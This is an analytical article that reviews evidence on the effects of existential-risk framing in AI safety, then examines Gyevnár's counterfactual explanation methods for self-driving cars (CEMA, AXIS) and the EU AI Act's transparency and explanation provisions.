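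### Does the framing drive researchers away?

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence on the first drawback. They surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants. They cite Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's work on the divide but did not set out to test the review's claims. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than researchers in governance or sociotechnical work did. One governance researcher, discussing a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, said that "the safety groups have money and presence".

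So some people may well feel like outsiders, but the study gives little reason to blame talk of extinction. Interviewees said they had trouble finding the right collaborators, and survey respondents named lack of time and funding as the biggest obstacles to research with human participants. Respondents from different disciplines also largely agreed on how serious each of four scenarios was, including human extinction. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through that same conference, where they were unlikely to find anyone whom the existential-risk framing had driven out of the field.

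### Does it mislead the public?

The best experimental evidence concerns a related claim, that stories about extinction distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, either all about AI's existential risks, all about its immediate harms or all about its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how great their impact would be.

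Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The main evidence of reduced concern came from the second experiment, where participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051), and the third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in the third experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

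This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry about what people take "AI safety" to mean, and Hoes and Gilardi asked people about AI, not about that term. Someone can worry about deepfakes and still think that AI safety researchers work only on superintelligence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also do not show whether existential-risk stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

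Swoboda and colleagues consider institutions more directly. They divide the distraction argument into four claims about existential-risk talk: that it increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence, lets companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. They find the argument largely unsupported. They think the success of ChatGPT explains the investment better than existential-risk talk does, and they note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They concede that some trade-offs between present and future risks are possible.

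Their examples show that politicians can attend to present harms while others talk about extinction, but not what those politicians would have done without that talk. Risto Uuk, one of the team, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so he has a stake in the matter too. Swoboda and colleagues published the article in *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026, but their preprint came out in January 2025, a month before the review's, so it was not written in reply.

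### Does it create resistance to safety measures?

The third drawback has the least evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. Many people therefore do not accept the premise, but neither figure shows that they oppose safety measures. Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment comes closer to the question because it measured support for AI governance, but their article focuses on how people rated the risks.

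Newsom's decisions fit Kasirzadeh's argument, since the bill about catastrophe failed and the bills about present harms became law. But his stated reasons for rejecting the first bill were the burden on California's AI companies and its neglect of smaller models, not disbelief in catastrophe. There is also evidence that framing AI safety around catastrophe can attract political interest. *Big bang, low bar* says existential risk from AI was discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street even before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

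In February 2025 the British government changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, which it had set up around the time of that summit, to the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This focus is narrower than the broad view, but it differs from the catastrophe-centred view because it includes crimes such as fraud.

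*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also divides the subject differently from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. It defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and associates it with settings where nobody is attacking the system. Under that definition, about one in eight of the papers in their 2025 review, those on adversarial attacks, would belong to a different field.

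## His research on explaining self-driving cars and on EU transparency law

Gyevnár's technical research deals with self-driving cars that change lanes, enter roundabouts and wait at junctions. This counts as safety research under the broad view of AI safety, and explainability falls under "lack of monitoring" in the 2025 review.

His main method is CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent Systems), which Gyevnár, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*.

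### How CEMA explains a lane change

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a junction in the right-hand lane. Another car cuts in from the left and slows down, and the self-driving car moves to the left lane. When a passenger asks why, CEMA answers that the lane change will shorten the journey. If the passenger then asks why it will, CEMA adds that the other car is slower and is braking to turn right. Philosophers call the first explanation teleological, because it gives the purpose of the lane change, and the second mechanistic, because it gives the events that led to it.

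CEMA gets both answers from counterfactual simulation, which means re-running a situation from an earlier moment to see how it could have gone differently. The simulator comes from IGP2, the planning software from Gyevnár's internship, which tries out manoeuvres against its predictions of what other vehicles will do. CEMA uses it as follows:

1. Go back to a moment before the lane change.
2. Simulate 100 futures from there. The other vehicles behave differently from one future to the next, and the car changes lanes in some futures and not in others.
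3. For each future, record whether the car changed lanes, what the other vehicles did, and how the car scored on each of the planner's rewards, such as journey time, smoothness and avoiding collisions.
4. Work out which rewards and events go with the lane change.

For an explanation by purpose, CEMA takes each reward's average over the futures with the lane change and subtracts its average over the futures without it. It then ranks the rewards by the size of the difference, ignoring the sign. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the car changes lanes in 60 futures and stays put in 40, and higher scores are better:

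| Reward (invented scores) | Average with lane change | Average without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey time | −10 | −16 | +6 |
| Sideways acceleration | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Journey time ranks first, so the explanation is "to arrive sooner". Sideways acceleration ranks second, as a cost of the manoeuvre. The ranking depends on how the planner scales its rewards. If the planner scored sideways acceleration in units ten times smaller, that difference would become −20 and rank first.

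Gyevnár and his co-authors compare this calculation to measuring the effect of a treatment in a randomised trial. But the planner chooses when to change lanes, whereas a trial assigns the treatment at random. If the planner tends to change lanes when the other car brakes, the difference in journey time partly reflects the braking.

For an explanation by mechanism, CEMA goes back further, to the start of the car's previous action before the lane change. It describes each vehicle with yes-or-no features, such as "decelerates", "is slower than us" or "turns right". It then fits a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, to see which features best predict the lane change. It analyses the periods before and after the lane change begins separately, because a feature that favours the manoeuvre early and counts against it later could otherwise seem irrelevant. In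 the example, CEMA picks out the other car cutting in from the first period and its slowing down from the second.

The approach follows a psychological theory by Tadeg Quillien and Chris Lucas, one of Gyevnár's supervisors. They propose that people choose causes by imagining alternatives close to what happened and noticing which events tend to accompany the outcome. CEMA turns its highest-ranked causes into sentences with a rule-based grammar program, because a neural language model might invent details. CEMA can't yet parse passengers' questions, so the researchers coded every question by hand.

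### Tests in simulation

Gyevnár and colleagues tested CEMA on four scenarios: the lane change, a right turn at a junction, a roundabout, and a merge into a queue of waiting cars. In each, the causes it selected agreed with explanations that the planner's developers had published in 2021. This is a reasonable first check, but Gyevnár was one of those developers, and the team judged the agreement without a numerical score.

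They then made the scenarios more crowded. The lane-change scenario now had two extra lanes and 20 vehicles in total, which produced 180 features, most of them irrelevant to the manoeuvre. CEMA still found the same main causes. It also found them when the researchers used far fewer than 100 simulated futures, and when they made the predictions about other vehicles increasingly uniform. This last result is useful if a car's predictions are poor, but it may also mean that the explanations are not very sensitive to what the car expected, which is part of why it acted.

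All of this depends on a planner like IGP2, which works with named manoeuvres and separate rewards. For a car controlled by a single neural network, someone would have to supply a suitable simulator and a way of translating the car's behaviour into those terms.

### What people thought of the explanations

To compare CEMA's explanations with human ones, the team asked 54 people to watch short animations and explain in their own words what the car did. They kept 25 of the best explanations for each scenario. Another 200 people then watched two scenarios each and rated ten explanations per scenario from 1 to 5. Half of them saw CEMA's explanations in bold with a note that they came from the car, while the other half weren't told which explanations were CEMA's.

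The appendix gives these estimated average ratings for people with no experience of autonomous vehicles:

| | CEMA's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's marked in bold | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| No marking | 3.09 | 3.10 |

Overall, CEMA's explanations did about as well as carefully chosen ones by non-experts, with no statistically significant difference between them (p = 0.21). This is a good result for a program that writes very short sentences. The main text also reports that CEMA did significantly better when people did not know which explanations came from the car. But unless the appendix mislabels its reference category, its figures show a small advantage for CEMA only when people did know.

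The evidence on trust is weaker. Half of the 200 people answered nine questions about trust in self-driving cars before seeing any explanations, and the other half answered them afterwards. Average trust was 2.85 out of 5 in the first group and 2.96 in the second. The largest difference was on whether the cars' decisions are predictable, with averages of 3.10 and 3.33. Because the groups were made up of different people, the study didn't measure whether anyone's trust changed. The second group had read human explanations alongside CEMA's, so the difference can't be attributed to CEMA alone.

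The team reports the rise as statistically significant, with p = 0.032. The appendix describes ordinary Wald tests, which compare an estimate with its standard error, and mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. Correcting for just the study's two main hypotheses would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and the result would no longer be significant. More seriously, the model treats the 1,800 answers as independent, although each person gave nine. Someone who thinks self-driving cars are reliable will probably also feel safe in one, so the true uncertainty is larger than reported. The study gives little reason to believe that explanations raised trust.

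Even a clear rise in trust would not show that people were safer. Trust is useful when it matches how well a car drives, and a fluent explanation might make people trust a car that drives badly. In all four scenarios, the car's decision was sensible according to the expert explanations. A better test would mix good decisions with faulty ones and measure whether explanations help people tell them apart. Participants also watched animations from above, which is very different from sitting in a car as it pulls out in front of traffic.

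### Why people prefer purposes

The survey of 54 people covered 14 scenarios in all. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnár, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used the full set to study what kinds of explanation people give and like. Each participant answered four prompts about a car: what it did, why it did this to reach its goal, how the situation influenced it, and what changes to the situation would have made it act differently. Half of the participants were told that it was a self-driving car, and the other half only that it was a car. A second group of 382 people then rated 986 of the explanations.

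Raters preferred explanations by purpose and by mechanism to counterfactual ones, such as "if there were no pedestrians, the car would have sped up". The advantage was small and about the same for both. The best predictor of a high rating was how much the rater thought an explanation dealt with the car's goals or intentions. Whether the writer believed that a person or a machine was driving made no detectable difference. Unprompted, 38% of plain descriptions mentioned purposes, using phrases such as "waited to" or "in order to".

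This seems to conflict with earlier experiments, in which people found counterfactual explanations more satisfying. Those experiments used simple rules, such as whether someone's blood alcohol was over the legal limit. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that people treat a more complex system as an agent with goals, so they want to know its reasons.

The wording of the prompts is another possible explanation. The counterfactual prompt asked people to describe changes to the scenario, but the raters judged how well the answers explained what the car had done, so these answers were likely to score worse. The link between perceived purpose and quality may also arise partly because the same raters scored both, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it generously on both scales.

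The results still support CEMA's design, since it uses counterfactuals to find causes but usually gives the passenger a purpose or a mechanism. The researchers also warn that saying "the car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" could make a machine seem more human than it is, and that a company might use such language after a crash to deflect attention from its engineers. They acknowledge that they recruited only Americans and that, because they measured opinions, they don't know whether explaining a car's purpose helps people predict what it will do.

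### Adding a language model

In 2025 Gyevnár and his three supervisors combined counterfactual simulation with a language model in a method they call AXIS (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025, *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*). AXIS needs only a simulator in which it can override what the vehicles do, while CEMA needs a model that gives probabilities for what every vehicle may do next.

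The language model receives a description of the scene and the user's question, then chooses an experiment. It can remove a vehicle, add one, change how one acts, or look up what a vehicle was doing at a certain time. The simulator runs the experiment and returns the result as text. The model then drafts an explanation and either tries another experiment or stops, for up to ten rounds. In the lane-change scenario, one model removed the other car, which left the self-driving car with nothing to avoid, and so identified the other car as the cause.

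The team tried five language models on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, scored the explanations, and no people took part. AXIS raised the correctness scores of all five models by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale, compared with asking them to explain the scene without a simulator. Explanations from four of the five models also made Claude better at picking the car's destination from four options. Claude's predictions of the car's next action improved with two models' explanations and got worse with the other three.

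These gains probably overstate how much AXIS helps. For each question, the researchers reported the explanation from the round to which Claude gave the highest scores for correctness and preference, while the models without a simulator had only one attempt. Choosing the best of several attempts raises the average score even if the simulations don't improve the explanations. The gains in destination prediction are harder to dismiss because the researchers didn't use prediction scores to choose the round.

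Using a language model also brings back the unreliability that CEMA's fixed grammar avoided. The language model Llama 3.3 sometimes tested an irrelevant vehicle late on and then based its whole explanation on that last result. Claude, used as a judge, often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances that a passenger might not want. Gyevnár and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation with people. Newer language models may make fewer of these mistakes, but they would still need to be tested against human judgement.

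### What transparency is for

While working on CEMA, Gyevnár also wrote about the law with Nick Ferguson, a fellow computer scientist at Edinburgh, and Burkhard Schafer of Edinburgh Law School. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), they argue that explainable AI researchers tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm and a goal in itself, while the European Union's AI Act treats it as a means to ends such as accountability and human rights.

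Suppose a bank uses AI to refuse someone a loan. A researcher might show which facts about the applicant counted most in the model's calculation. But the applicant may want to know whether the bank used wrong information, who is responsible, and how to contest the refusal. Even an accurate list of the most important facts could fail to help with any of this. The three authors also worry that lawmakers might expect too much of explanation software and write requirements that nobody can meet.

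They distinguish transparency that helps users from transparency that shows compliance. In the 2021 draft they analysed, Article 13 served the first by requiring that users of high-risk AI systems be able to interpret the output. Other articles served the second through technical documents, risk management and logs. The authors make four proposals:

- **Definitions:** Lawmakers and researchers should define terms such as transparency and explainability, and match explanations to the audience and the level of risk. In high-risk cases people should be able to question the system and intervene.
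- **Legal status:** Many explanation tools are themselves AI systems under the Act. Regulators should assess a tool together with the system it explains.
- **Certification:** Assessors should check whether explanations are correct and how they affect people, because a wrong explanation may do more harm than none. Academics should join the bodies that write technical standards, where industry has a lot of influence.
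- **Data:** Researchers should explain how flaws in a dataset affect a system, for example by deliberately distorting the data and observing what changes.

The contrast between the two fields is somewhat oversimplified. The authors acknowledge that some explainable AI researchers already study users and social context, and they cite work to support their description of the field but do not measure how common the narrow view is. However, Gyevnár's own later experiments fit the description fairly well. They tested whether explanations were correct, satisfying and good for trust, but not whether a passenger or a crash investigator could use one to contest a decision or assign responsibility.

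AXIS also conflicts a little with the second proposal. In 2023 Gyevnár and his co-authors argued against the general use of explanation tools that work with any model, because they lose knowledge of the task. He and his supervisors present AXIS as a method for any trained system with a simulator, although someone still has to adapt AXIS's descriptions of actions to each task.

### The Act as adopted

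The adopted Act keeps a transparency duty for high-risk systems in Article 13, but the vagueness that Gyevnár and colleagues criticised in the draft remains. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) argues that the Act sets no tangible threshold for how transparent such a system must be, so developers have to guess.

Article 86 is closer to what the three authors wanted. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and for the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, which is the organisation using the system, must provide the explanation. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, says in *Consumers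 right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it called for this right and that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, Article 86 treats explanation as a means to an end, much as the 2023 paper recommends.

Article 86 does little for the passenger in Gyevnár's example. It applies only to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and a lane change is unlikely to count as a decision with legal effects. Even among the listed uses, it excludes safety components used in managing road traffic, as Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* explains. The right also does not apply where other EU law already provides it. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, therefore expects it to have limited practical effect beside the similar right in the EU's General Data Protection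 Regulation.

The EU has also postponed part of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in late July 2026. It moved the start of the main duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These include the transparency duty in Article 13, which therefore does not yet apply. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. According to the 2023 paper, such standards were likely to matter a great deal because the Act itself gives developers so little detail.

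Whether Article 86 already applies is less clear. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), published before the change, gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. The right to an explanation therefore appears to apply already. But the rules defining high-risk systems are postponed, so a company could argue that Article 86 has no such systems to cover until December 2027.
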